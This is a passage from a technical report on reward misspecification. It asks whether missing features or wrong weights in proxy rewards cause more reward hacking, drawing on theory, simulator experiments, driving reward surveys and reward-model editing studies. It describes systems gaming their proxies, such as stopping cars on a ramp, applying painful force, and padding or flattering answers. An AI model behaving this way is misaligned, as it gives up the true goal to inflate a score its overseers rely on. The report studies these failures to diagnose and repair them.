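| True values | Proxy values | Fault | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | One room left out | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Two rooms left out | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Equal weights | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Equal weights | Yes |

In the last row, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 on the proxy and cleaning only the kitchen scores 1, but their true values are 2.5 and 3. An omitted feature or a wrong weight can be harmless or hackable, depending on how much the lost detail matters.

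Hackability does not determine regret, though. The equal weights in the last row are a hackable proxy, but a robot with time for all three rooms will clean them all, so it loses no true reward by optimising the proxy fully. The proxy in the first row is not hackable, yet a robot that optimises it has no reason to clean the kitchen and may lose a third of the true reward.

The main theorem covers all policies, including every randomised one. If two rewards are not hackable over this set, and neither gives every policy the same score, they rank all policies identically. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation, and randomising lets it vary those frequencies smoothly. So if the two rewards differ at all in their exchange rates, some small change in the frequencies will raise one reward and lower the other.

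For example, suppose two features have true weights of 1 and 1, and proxy weights of 1 and 1.01. Giving up one unit of the first for .995 of the second raises the proxy by about .005 and lowers the true reward by .005. Under the theorem, this proxy is hackable, and so is one that omits an enormously important feature. Both are still hackable if we consider only nearly optimal policies. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always a proxy that scores two policies as equal where the true reward ranks one higher, but never reverses the true ranking.

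Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, and note that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it clearly too restrictive, because only a rescaled version of the true reward meets it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a learned reward can meet the definition, but the proof covers a set of just two policies. Skalse and colleagues' theorem is good evidence against trusting any approximate reward without limit. It can't show whether features or weights are the bigger risk, because it doesn't measure the size of the loss.

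### Rewarding a means as an end

Some small errors in a reward do cause large losses. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that give credit for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. Their example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and at each step the system has a small chance of moving from it to a preparatory state. The preparatory state has a reward of −1 per step and leads to the goal. The goal gives a large reward and returns the system to the common state.

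Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 and the chance of moving on is 1%. A system that always tries to move on averages .97 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives the preparatory state a reward of 1 instead of −1, and is otherwise correct. Staying in that state forever gets 1 per step on the proxy, while going round the cycle averages .99. The system stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

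The proxy's error of 2 does a lot of damage even though the reward for reaching the goal is 100. The system can reach the goal in only about 1% of steps, so the goal adds less than 1 to the average reward, and an error of 2 is large by comparison. The features here are the shares of time spent in each state. The proxy is wrong by 2 on a feature that ranges from 0 to 1, so the regret bound is 2, and the actual regret is 1.97.

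Rewarding something whose true value is negative is a sign error, which counts as a feature error here. The example also works with a pure weight error. Suppose the preparatory state is truly worth .1 per step and the proxy gives it 1. The best policy then earns .98, while the system again stays in that state and earns .1, losing about 90% of the achievable reward. On a common scale, the goal is worth .98 and the preparatory state .1, but the proxy reverses their order by putting the preparatory state slightly ahead. Because the reward has no diminishing returns, the system goes all the way to the wrong extreme.

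Marklund and colleagues also explain how such errors get into learned rewards. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. A common method of reward learning assumes that people compare only the rewards within the two pieces of behaviour they see, but people also consider what each is likely to lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this way between single steps, and the data is unlimited, the learned reward for each state equals its long-term value, apart from a constant. More data of the same kind will therefore not correct some errors in the weights, which weakens the first section's suggestion that data can repair a listed feature more easily than a missing one.

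The theorem about severe losses applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever a system can rarely revisit its goal but can easily linger in a promising state that gives little reward. They point to agents in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* that stopped at the top of a ladder on the way to a key. Designers who add rewards for progress can in principle avoid the problem, because there is a known way to add them without changing which policies are better.

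### Is value fragile?

The best-known argument that omissions are disastrous is informal. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, argues that human value has several dimensions and that losing one of them could make the future worthless. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay one perfect experience forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not actual discovery, would be content with an illusion. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky adds that "Not every single blow will shatter all value", so his claim applies only to some dimensions.

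These examples assume that the dimensions of value don't simply add up. If value were a sum of four equal parts, losing one would remove a quarter of the total, and the others might grow. A single loss can bring the total to zero only if value works more like a product or a gate. The logarithmic recommender works like a product, since adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the amounts. Omitting a feature there can be as bad as losing almost the whole budget, while moderate weight errors do little harm. Yudkowsky's claim is plausible for consciousness, without which the other dimensions may have no value to anyone. It is less obvious for novelty. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) points out that some people say they would accept endless repetition of an excellent experience or a life inside a convincing illusion.

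Katja Grace objects in *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019) that the usual examples leave a value out entirely. She expects a system that learned human values from data to get them slightly wrong. She compares forgetting consciousness to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils, whereas the faces a trained model produces are imperfect but usually look like faces. In this report's terms, Yudkowsky's examples have missing features, while Grace expects small errors in weights and measurement. The calculations above support her on weights, as long as the learned reward has the right shape and no important weight is close to zero. *Formalizing the fragility of values* also holds that small changes to a set of values usually have small effects, but notes that adding a single minus sign produces the worst possible outcome.

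Measurement errors are harder to dismiss. A learned measure of well-being may be accurate for ordinary feeds and badly wrong for strange ones, and an optimiser can search among the strange ones. Carlsmith considers this the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility. Two rewards may agree on familiar cases but be unrelated over a much larger space, so that a very high proxy reward is no evidence about the true one. He adds that the argument is not airtight, because someone still has to show when and why the two rewards become unrelated.

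*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives part of an answer. It treats the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and examines how the true reward changes as the proxy score rises. If extreme errors are very rare and the error is independent of the true reward, the true reward also rises without limit. If extreme errors are common enough, a very high proxy score almost always comes from a huge error, and the true reward is on average no better than without optimisation. The size of a typical error matters less than how often extreme ones occur. Kwa and colleagues caution that errors are probably not independent of the true reward in practice.

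Grace also questions whether flawed values would stay in place long enough to ruin everything. Unless an AI system takes control suddenly, people can keep correcting it, and the outcome depends on whether they do so faster than its influence grows. The unlimited losses that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe likewise require the proxy to stay fixed throughout optimisation. People also have to notice the decline to correct it, and a feature left out of the reward because it is hard to measure may be left out of the monitoring for the same reason.

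## Tests on hand-written rewards

The calculations in the previous section assume that training finds the behaviour with the highest proxy reward. Real training usually falls short of that, and how close it gets depends partly on network size and training length. In 2022, Pan and colleagues published the first direct comparison of weight errors and feature errors under these conditions. Their networks were tiny by today's standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but later work on the same simulators has focused on feature errors and has not replaced the comparison.

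### Nine faulty rewards

The four simulators cover traffic and a pandemic, both from the first section, as well as diabetes and an Atari game. In the traffic simulator, the AI system controls cars that drive among human-like drivers, either where an on-ramp joins a highway or where four lanes narrow to one. The pandemic simulator is based on data from Austin, Texas, and the system can change the level of social distancing once a day. In the diabetes simulator, it sets a patient's insulin dose every five minutes. The Atari game is *Riverraid*, in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

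For each simulator, Pan and colleagues wrote a true reward and one to four faulty proxies. They trained networks of increasing size on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Pan and colleagues' label | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty on acceleration too small | Misweighting | No |
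| Traffic | Penalty on lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Penalty on health costs too small | Misweighting | No |
| *Riverraid* | Weight on smooth movement too small | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Political cost ignored | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| *Riverraid* | Penalty on shooting added | Ontological | No |
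| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |

One of the four misweighted proxies did harm, compared with three of the four ontological ones and the single error of scope.

The sudden falls came when networks above a certain size found a different strategy. With average speed as the proxy, small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway no longer had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did commute times, because the people in the stopped cars never arrived. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it meant strict rules when the public saw little sign of disease.

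Other ways of making the systems more capable had similar effects. When Pan and colleagues allowed finer control of a car's acceleration, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.

### How much nine cases can show

If the five harmful results were distributed at random among the nine proxies, at most one would come from the misweighted proxies about one time in six (one-sided exact test, p ≈ .17). The cases are also not independent, since four of them share the traffic simulator.

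Some of the entries are also doubtful. The table records no harm from the misweighted *Riverraid* proxy, but that result comes from varying the size of the network. When Pan and colleagues varied the length of training, the true reward rose at first and then fell. If this proxy counts as harmful, the comparison becomes two of four against four of five, and p rises to .40. The other *Riverraid* result is also somewhat doubtful, because some systems trained with the shooting penalty exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level. If both proxies count as harmful, p returns to .17.

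Some of the labels also fit poorly. Pan and colleagues define an ontological error as using different quantities to capture the same concept, such as speed in place of commute time. Ignoring political cost doesn't fit that definition, because it is an omission. The diabetes proxy is close to an omission too. The true reward is the expected cost of treatment to a patient without much money, at about $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. The proxy measures only the health risk that leads to emergency visits and ignores the price of insulin.

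Leaving out a feature is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the tally depends on whether these two cases count as weight errors. If they do, three of the six weight errors did harm, compared with two of the other three proxies.

The size of each weight error matters even more, but Pan and colleagues do not report how far they lowered each weight. In the recommender with diminishing returns, halving one weight did little harm, but cutting it to a hundredth did a great deal. The three harmless misweightings may have been mild, but the omission in the pandemic probably was not. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses the same simulator and lists a weight of 10 for the missing political cost, and 10, 0.1 and 0.01 for the remaining features. The features are on different scales, so these weights are only a rough guide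 to importance. A fair comparison would lower one feature's weight in steps from its true value to zero.

### Correlation and detection

Pan and colleagues also checked whether the harmful proxies were simply poorly correlated with the true reward. They took each network at two points, early in training and at its highest proxy reward, ran it 30 times at each, and calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward. Most correlations were clearly positive, including for proxies that did harm. They were lower after training but still high. The only negative correlation was for average speed at the merge, which was also among the clearest cases of reward hacking. A designer who finds a good correlation on ordinary behaviour therefore learns little about what will happen when the proxy is optimised. McClelland's frontiers similarly showed that the correlation can be a poor guide to the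 value of the choice.

Monitoring behaviour might help when checking the reward is not enough. Pan and colleagues tested a detector that compared each trained network with a trusted one that people had found acceptable. At regular steps, it measured the distance between the two networks' action probabilities, then took the average or range of these distances. The score below is the chance that the detector rates a problematic network as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

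| Fault in the proxy | Problematic networks | Score, average distance | Score, range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting, merge | 7 of 10 | 81% | 76% |
| Misweighting, narrowing lanes | 9 of 12 | 89% | 74% |
| Speed monitored only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 75% | 57% |
| Speed in place of commute time | 7 of 23 | 55% | 71% |
| Political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 60% | 88% |

Average distance detected the weight errors best and was close to guessing for two of the three feature errors. This may be because a wrong weight shifts behaviour a little all the time, while a missing feature changes it drastically in a few situations. But the range of distances does not show the same advantage for weight errors, and the samples are very small. Seven problematic networks and three acceptable ones give only 21 pairs, so each pair moves the score by almost 5 points.

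The second column also fits poorly with the main results. Only one of the two misweighted traffic proxies did harm according to those results, yet in both road layouts most of the networks labelled under misweighting were problematic. This suggests that a proxy marked "no misalignment" in the main table may still produce bad behaviour. Across the five rows, the share of problematic networks is 73% for misweighting and 42% for the other faults. This does not show that weight errors are worse, because one of the authors labelled the networks by comparing their true rewards with one another, and left out the ambiguous ones.

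### Later work on the same simulators

*Correlated Proxies* repeats three of the feature errors, with five training runs each, and gives a better idea of how much harm they do. It compares policies trained on the proxy with ordinary policies, such as a standard model of human driving, and with policies trained on the true reward. All figures are median true rewards, and values nearer zero are better.

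| Simulator | Ordinary policy | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −0.93 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −2.65 | −29.57 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −43.4 | −599.0 |

In traffic, training on the proxy lost about 41 times as much as training on the true reward gained. The ratio was 18 for diabetes and 1.8 for the pandemic. Feature errors can therefore make a trained system much worse than no training. There is no matching experiment with wrong weights, so these results can't show which kind of error does more harm.

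The diabetes experiment also reverses the original one, in which Pan and colleagues treated cost as the true reward and the patient's health as the proxy. Here health is the true reward, and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. Training did harm in both versions, as one would expect if most patients care about both health and cost and each proxy neglects one of them.

Some proposed repairs depend on an assumption about which part of the reward is wrong. Liu and colleagues train a system to do well under the worst reward that still correlates with the proxy to a chosen degree. In one version, they assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and search for the worst weights. This version protects against uncertainty about the weights only if the designers have already listed the right features.

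*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* attributes many failures to people misjudging how small rewards add up over time, which is closer to a weight error. The method learns a correction from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours and adds it to the proxy reward. It tries to lower the reward for bad behaviour without changing other rewards. On Pan and colleagues' simulators it worked better than learning a reward from scratch, and correcting the reward for a few kinds of step may be enough. But the correction can depend on anything in the situation, so it can supply a missing feature as easily as adjust a weight, and we can't tell from its success which of the two was wrong.

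### How many crashes a driving reward accepts

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence of which faults designers actually make. They surveyed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of the rewards in detail, often by writing to their designers.

For nine of these rewards, it was possible to calculate the value of three outcomes: reaching the destination, crashing halfway there, and never leaving the parking space. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to crashing than to staying parked.

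They then calculated how often a car could crash before leaving it parked would score higher. Suppose a successful trip earns S points, a trip that crashes halfway loses C points overall, and staying parked earns nothing. Driving then scores higher on average as long as there are more than C/S successful trips for each crash. If S is 10 and C is 100, driving scores higher even if the car crashes about once in 11 trips. Requiring 100,000 successful trips per crash would take a loss of a million points, so a penalty that looks severe next to the other terms can be thousands of times too small.

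None of the nine rewards required driving more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would allow 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues estimated for such a driver. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety does not apply.

Where a reward does penalise collisions, this is a weight error of a kind that the research on prediction hardly covers. Crashes are rare and extremely harmful. If one trip in 10,000 ends in a crash, the crash feature has a standard deviation of .01. Putting all the features on a common scale and using unit weights would then make one crash count as much as 100 standard deviations of, say, progress. That penalty is large but may still be far too small for a serious collision.

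Knox and colleagues discuss a defence of the low crash penalties. A system crashes often early in training, so if it faces the full penalty from the start, it may learn never to move. They suggest raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves. Their calculations concern the rewards themselves and do not show how often those rewards caused the trained cars to crash.

The survey also found many feature errors. At least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or steering straight, instead of outcomes. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the car failed to take the fastest line partly because its reward favoured staying in the middle of the track. Both kinds of error were common, and the survey doesn't show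 which did more harm.

Designing rewards by trial and error helps explain why some errors remain. All eight research teams that described their design process started with a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or features until the system behaved acceptably. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published work, perhaps because the designers had noticed and removed them. Trial and error is much less likely to reveal a crash penalty that is a thousand times too small, especially if the cars in the simulator still crash for other reasons.

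### When experts only have to choose the weights

Surveys of finished rewards mix errors in features with errors in weights. Booth, Knox and colleagues separated the two in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) by fixing the features and asking 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to choose only the weights.

The task takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The system should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The experts assigned a reward to each of four conditions: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1, in that order, reproduce the true goal exactly.

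Of the 30 experts, 16 (53%) submitted reward values whose best policy was wrong in at least some layouts of the food and water. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards worked.

One expert set the reward at −.05 when the system is both hungry and thirsty, .5 when it is only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 when it is neither. When food and water are close together, the system still gets more reward by going to eat. On the smaller of the two grids, they can be nine steps apart, and the system has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty again before it reaches the food. Its best policy is then to stay at the water and go hungry.

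Most of the experts (83%) had ranked the conditions by how good each one seemed, and only 30% mentioned that the points accumulate. Marklund and colleagues analyse the same mistake, in which rewarding a step towards the goal keeps the system from reaching it. In their three-state example, rewarding the intermediate state a twentieth as much as the goal is enough to cause this if the goal is hard to reach.

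This looks like an error in the weights, although one could also call it a spurious feature, since the true reward gives nothing for quenching thirst alone. The experts had a complete list of conditions and only had to fill in four numbers, yet more than half of them failed, on a problem far simpler than driving. This is strong evidence against assuming that designers will get the weights approximately right. It also agrees with the earlier result that the order of the weights matters most, since the expert in the example tied two conditions that should have been ranked.

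Trial and error did not reliably help. The experts tried about four rewards on average. Twenty-two of them tried several and ended with one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Of those 22, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did substantially better with at least one of three standard training algorithms. One expert's final reward scored 1,031 with one of these algorithms, while a reward they had abandoned scored 138,092.

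Part of the difficulty is that the weights in a reward also affect how fast a system learns. Booth and colleagues trained systems on 5,196 sets of four numbers and ranked the sets by the true score accumulated during training. When they changed the learning rate or how much the system valued future rewards, the rankings barely agreed (rank correlations between .04 and .12). Some of the disagreement may be noise among sets that work about equally well. But a few sets did well in one setup and very badly in another, so there may be no single best set of weights. Studies of prediction don't have this problem, because a formula that predicts grades is not used to train a system.

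### Rewards written by language models

Language models now do much of this tuning. In a typical system, the model writes several rewards as code, the system trains a simulated robot on each, and the model revises the best one after seeing the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on 21 robotics tasks. Further rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains. According to the paper, this is probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights without changing the structure.

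We would expect this under the first premise if the first round usually finds adequate features and the weights then make little difference. Another possible explanation is that some of the tasks were already nearly solved. A further result fits the premise better. The paper measured how far each reward was from the benchmark's own hand-written reward, using a distance that is zero when the two favour the same behaviour. The robots improved over five rounds, but the rewards generally did not move closer to the hand-written ones, and the distance was almost uncorrelated with how well a robot did (rank correlations of −.08 and .08 on two sets of tasks), so quite different rewards can evidently train a robot to do the same task.

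The remaining faults look more like missing features. Two of the authors watched recordings of the robots and rated whether each one did the task as they would expect. In tasks with a humanoid robot, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two simple policies by hand that earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

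Better weights cannot remove a fault like this if the score contains nothing about force or gait. The evidence is limited, with only two raters, and the paper does not test features and weights separately. Two of the methods it describes do change them in separate steps. RF-Agent can alter either a reward's structure or its weights, and R* swaps components between rewards and then refits the numbers. Switching off one of these steps at a time would directly test which matters more.

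### A sum and a gate in a search agent

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a small language model, with 4 billion parameters, to answer questions by searching for information. The reward combined five components by adding them up. They covered the correctness of the answer and several aspects of the model's behaviour. In one run, the reward stayed near 0.50 while accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then added a gate that rewarded good behaviour only when the answer was correct, and concluded that the fault had been in the reward's structure, not its weights.

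The figures alone don't support that conclusion. With weights of .5 on correctness and .5 on behaviour, a model that loses 6.9 points of accuracy earns a higher reward if its behaviour score rises by more than 6.9 points. With weights of .9 and .1, the behaviour score would have to rise by 62 points to offset the same loss. A heavier weight on correctness might have prevented the fall without a gate, but Verma reports no runs that test a range of weights.

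A better argument for the gate comes from how such models learn. The training methods used in the book generate several answers to the same question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all get the same correctness score, which cancels out however large its weight. Only differences in behaviour then affect training, so the model learns to search and format nicely while answering wrongly. At an accuracy of about 20%, such groups are probably common. A gate gives no reward for behaviour in these groups, so they no longer teach the model to do this.

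Other runs make the cause of the fall harder to identify. A model trained on correctness alone also collapsed, although its reward contained no behaviour to exploit, so the five-part sum may have failed partly for some other reason. Without the behavioural components, the model also made far too many tool calls, which suggests that those features were worth having. Most configurations had only one run, and according to the book, a ranking based on 36 test questions changed when Verma used 500. Separating the effect of structure from that of weights would require training on the same five components with and without the gate, at several weights for correctness, with several runs of each.

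## Whether learned reward models lack features or misweigh them

Booth and colleagues could fix the features and ask experts only for weights because their task had four known conditions. A learned reward model has no list of known features, so separating feature errors from weight errors requires a different experiment.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models learn from people's choices between two answers through the Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952. It converts the answers' scores, r₁ and r₂, into the probability that a person prefers the first:

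P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the two answers score 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that the first is chosen is 1/(1 + .37), or .73. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The last layer is a weighted sum, so training it while the earlier layers stay fixed is a logistic regression, which is regression for yes-or-no outcomes. Each predictor is the difference between the two answers on one feature.

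The formula also shows how a spurious feature gets a weight. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which many open reward models are trained on. When only one answer in a pair used lists or similar structure, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. A model with no other feature would fit this by giving structure a weight of .64, the natural logarithm of .655/.345. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, which gives a weight of .18. A model that also measured quality perfectly would give structure only the weight people give it, but one that measured quality badly would give it some extra weight as a proxy for quality.

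### One reward, many lists of features

Suppose a reward equals an answer's quality plus half its length. We could also describe this reward using length and the sum of quality and length as the features, with a weight of 1 on the sum and −0.5 on length. The weight on length is then negative instead of positive, but every answer gets the same score.

The values in a network's last layer are usually mixtures of this kind, so we can learn little from the sign or size of a single weight. The boundary between features and weights also depends on which layer's outputs we call features. If we treat the final score as the only feature, with a weight of 1, every fault counts as a feature error.

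A workable test needs a fixed cut, and the natural place is just before the last layer. The test has three steps:

1. Freeze all the earlier layers.
2. Refit the last layer on clean pairs, in which the suspected spurious feature does not go along with quality. For length, the better answer should be the shorter one as often as the longer one.
3. Check on new pairs whether the fault has gone and whether the model still recognises good answers.

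If the refit removes the fault, the frozen layers already held the information needed, and the weights were wrong. This is the first section's test of whether more data could correct a fault without changing the set of features. The result doesn't depend on how we describe the features, because the refit can use any weighted sum of the layer's values.

The refit test classifies some faults differently from the earlier sections. Those sections treated rewarding length as a feature error because the designer had put an unwanted item on the list. But a language model computes something like length whether or not the designer wants it, so if the repair is to set its weight to zero, the refit test counts the fault as a weight error.

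A failed refit is harder to interpret, because the features may be missing or there may be too few clean pairs to estimate the weights. Dawes's rule of 15 observations per predictor would require 60,000 pairs for a layer with 4,000 values. Penalising large weights reduces that number, but a refit on few pairs can still fail because of noise.

### What refitting did for classifiers

The test comes from work on image and text classifiers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on data with a known spurious feature, then refitted only the last layer on a small balanced set. In one data set, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The worst group is the combination of bird and background on which a network does worst, such as waterbirds on land.

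| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Whether two sentences conflict | Words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Groups mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

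The refit matched or nearly matched the best methods that retrain the whole network. The networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. Average accuracy fell because the background helps on data where it usually matches the bird.

The features can also be missing. In another experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder to recognise in its bottom half. The two halves always agreed during training, so a network could get every answer right from the top half alone. When the halves disagreed in testing, accuracy in the worst group was 0%. A refit still recovered high accuracy when the bottom half showed other digits or clothes, but not when it showed cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1. The network did learn to tell cars from trucks when the halves disagreed in just 1% of the training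 images.

Refitting also sometimes repairs only part of a fault. Networks trained on ordinary photographs tend to classify by texture. Given images whose shape and texture conflicted, one such network classified by shape 21% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) likewise found on medical data that refitting can help the worst-performing group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

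### How reward models treat style

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested how five features affect the choices of people and reward models: length, structure, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature at a time, collected 100 pairs of answers for each feature, and asked three people to judge each pair. The choices of four reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs overall, and in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Having more of a feature correlated at −.12 with human choices and +.36 with reward models' choices.

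Reward models preferred structured and agreeable answers about as often as people did, contrary to some common complaints. Language models acting as judges, however, chose the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

These figures show the direction of a preference better than its strength. If two answers differ only in jargon, the jargon-filled one wins every time, whether the weight on jargon is .18 or .01. The models could therefore choose jargon far more often than people do while giving it little weight. The damage such a weight does depends on how far a system in training can increase the feature.

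### Editing the last layer

The experiments on reward models that come closest to a refit edit the last layer. Researchers first find how the layer's values change when, for example, an answer gets longer. They then subtract some or all of this pattern, called a direction, from the weights. A refit with enough clean data could produce the same weights, so a successful edit is evidence that the fault was in the weights.

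Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for five reward models. They removed the direction from the layer's values instead of the weights, but the resulting scores are identical. In an older model, the rank correlation between an answer's length and its score fell from .61 to .07. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, often favoured a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Editing reduced this fault too, along with the models' bias against correct answers that begin by admitting uncertainty. With all the edits combined, average accuracy on a general test fell only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

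*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edited eight reward models to correct subtler faults, such as invented authority and missing caveats in legal answers. Each faulty answer had about the same length and structure as the good one. On the targeted faults, the good answer scored higher in more of the pairs after the edits, an increase of 21.1 percentage points. That increase was 13.7 points larger than the one from fine-tuning on the same examples mixed with general preference data. On other faults, five models improved and three got worse by less than 2 points.

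All eight edits subtracted more than the whole direction, which turns a positive weight into a negative one. This makes sense for invented authority, which should lower an answer's score. It also means that some of the original weights had the wrong sign, which was the most damaging kind of error in the earlier calculations.

Neither paper trained a language model on its edited rewards, but *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did. Its method edits the last layer to reduce the influence of attributes such as length, confidence and flattery. Liu, Miao and colleagues trained two small models on the original and edited versions of one reward model, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the answers.

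| | Before training | Original reward | Edited reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: words per answer | 274 | 331 | 285 |
| Qwen3-4B: needless verbosity | .53 | .74 | .58 |
| Qwen3-4B: sycophancy | .06 | .08 | .04 |
| Qwen3-4B: quality, 1 to 10 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: words per answer | 301 | 318 | 291 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: needless verbosity | .66 | .70 | .55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: sycophancy | .06 | .11 | .03 |
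| Llama-3.2-3B: quality, 1 to 10 | 3.85 | 4.02 | 4.01 |

This is the best evidence that the wrong weights are the main problem, because it includes optimisation. Changing only the last layer removed most or all of the padding and flattery that training had added, without lowering quality. The edits also did better on average than two methods that retrain the reward model. If missing features had been the main problem, retraining should have done better than the edits, though a better retraining method might still have beaten them.

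The edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models from 33% to 51% on pairs, taken from a public comparison site, in which style conflicts with the human preference. That is a large gain, but it only brought the models to about chance, so much of the problem remained.

### Splitting the errors on formatted answers

One benchmark lets us estimate how much of the error comes from formatting. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested six reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers with varying formatting. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's values into many more features, with few active at once. Many of these features are easier to interpret than the original values. For example, one responds to the markers for bold text. They then switched off ten formatting-related features. Average accuracy across the six models was as follows.

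| Which answer has better formatting | Original models | Formatting features off |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| The incorrect one | 46.2% | 53.5% |

A model that ignored formatting should be right about 74% of the time in every row. In the last row, the original models were wrong 54% of the time. About 26 points of that are errors they would make even if both answers were formatted alike, and the other 28 are due to formatting. Switching off the ten features removed about a quarter of those 28 points.

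No adjustment for formatting can remove the remaining 26 points, so nearly half of the errors had another cause, even though the pairs were designed to expose bias towards formatting. These errors could come from missing features or from wrong weights on other features.

Cruder edits inside the network failed badly. When Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain answers from the values in several layers, overall accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. One model became strongly biased against formatting, with 21% accuracy when the correct answer had the better formatting and 82% when the incorrect one did. Subtracting in an early layer also changes what later layers compute.

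### Agreement with a mistaken user

Fein and colleagues found two faults that were hard to fix with a simple edit. The first is agreement with the user. When they added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that the reward models had answered correctly, the models agreed with the mistake 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this, but the models also became less likely to favour the right answer when the user had suggested it, or got worse in other ways.

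This looks like a missing feature. A reward model needs to distinguish agreement with a true statement from agreement with a false one. If the last layer has separate values for agreement and correctness, and the one for correctness is reliable, setting the weight on agreement to zero solves the problem. But if one direction represents both, reducing its weight reduces the effect of both on the reward. A failed refit would be stronger evidence, though, because Fein and colleagues removed only one direction, while a refit could have tested every combination.

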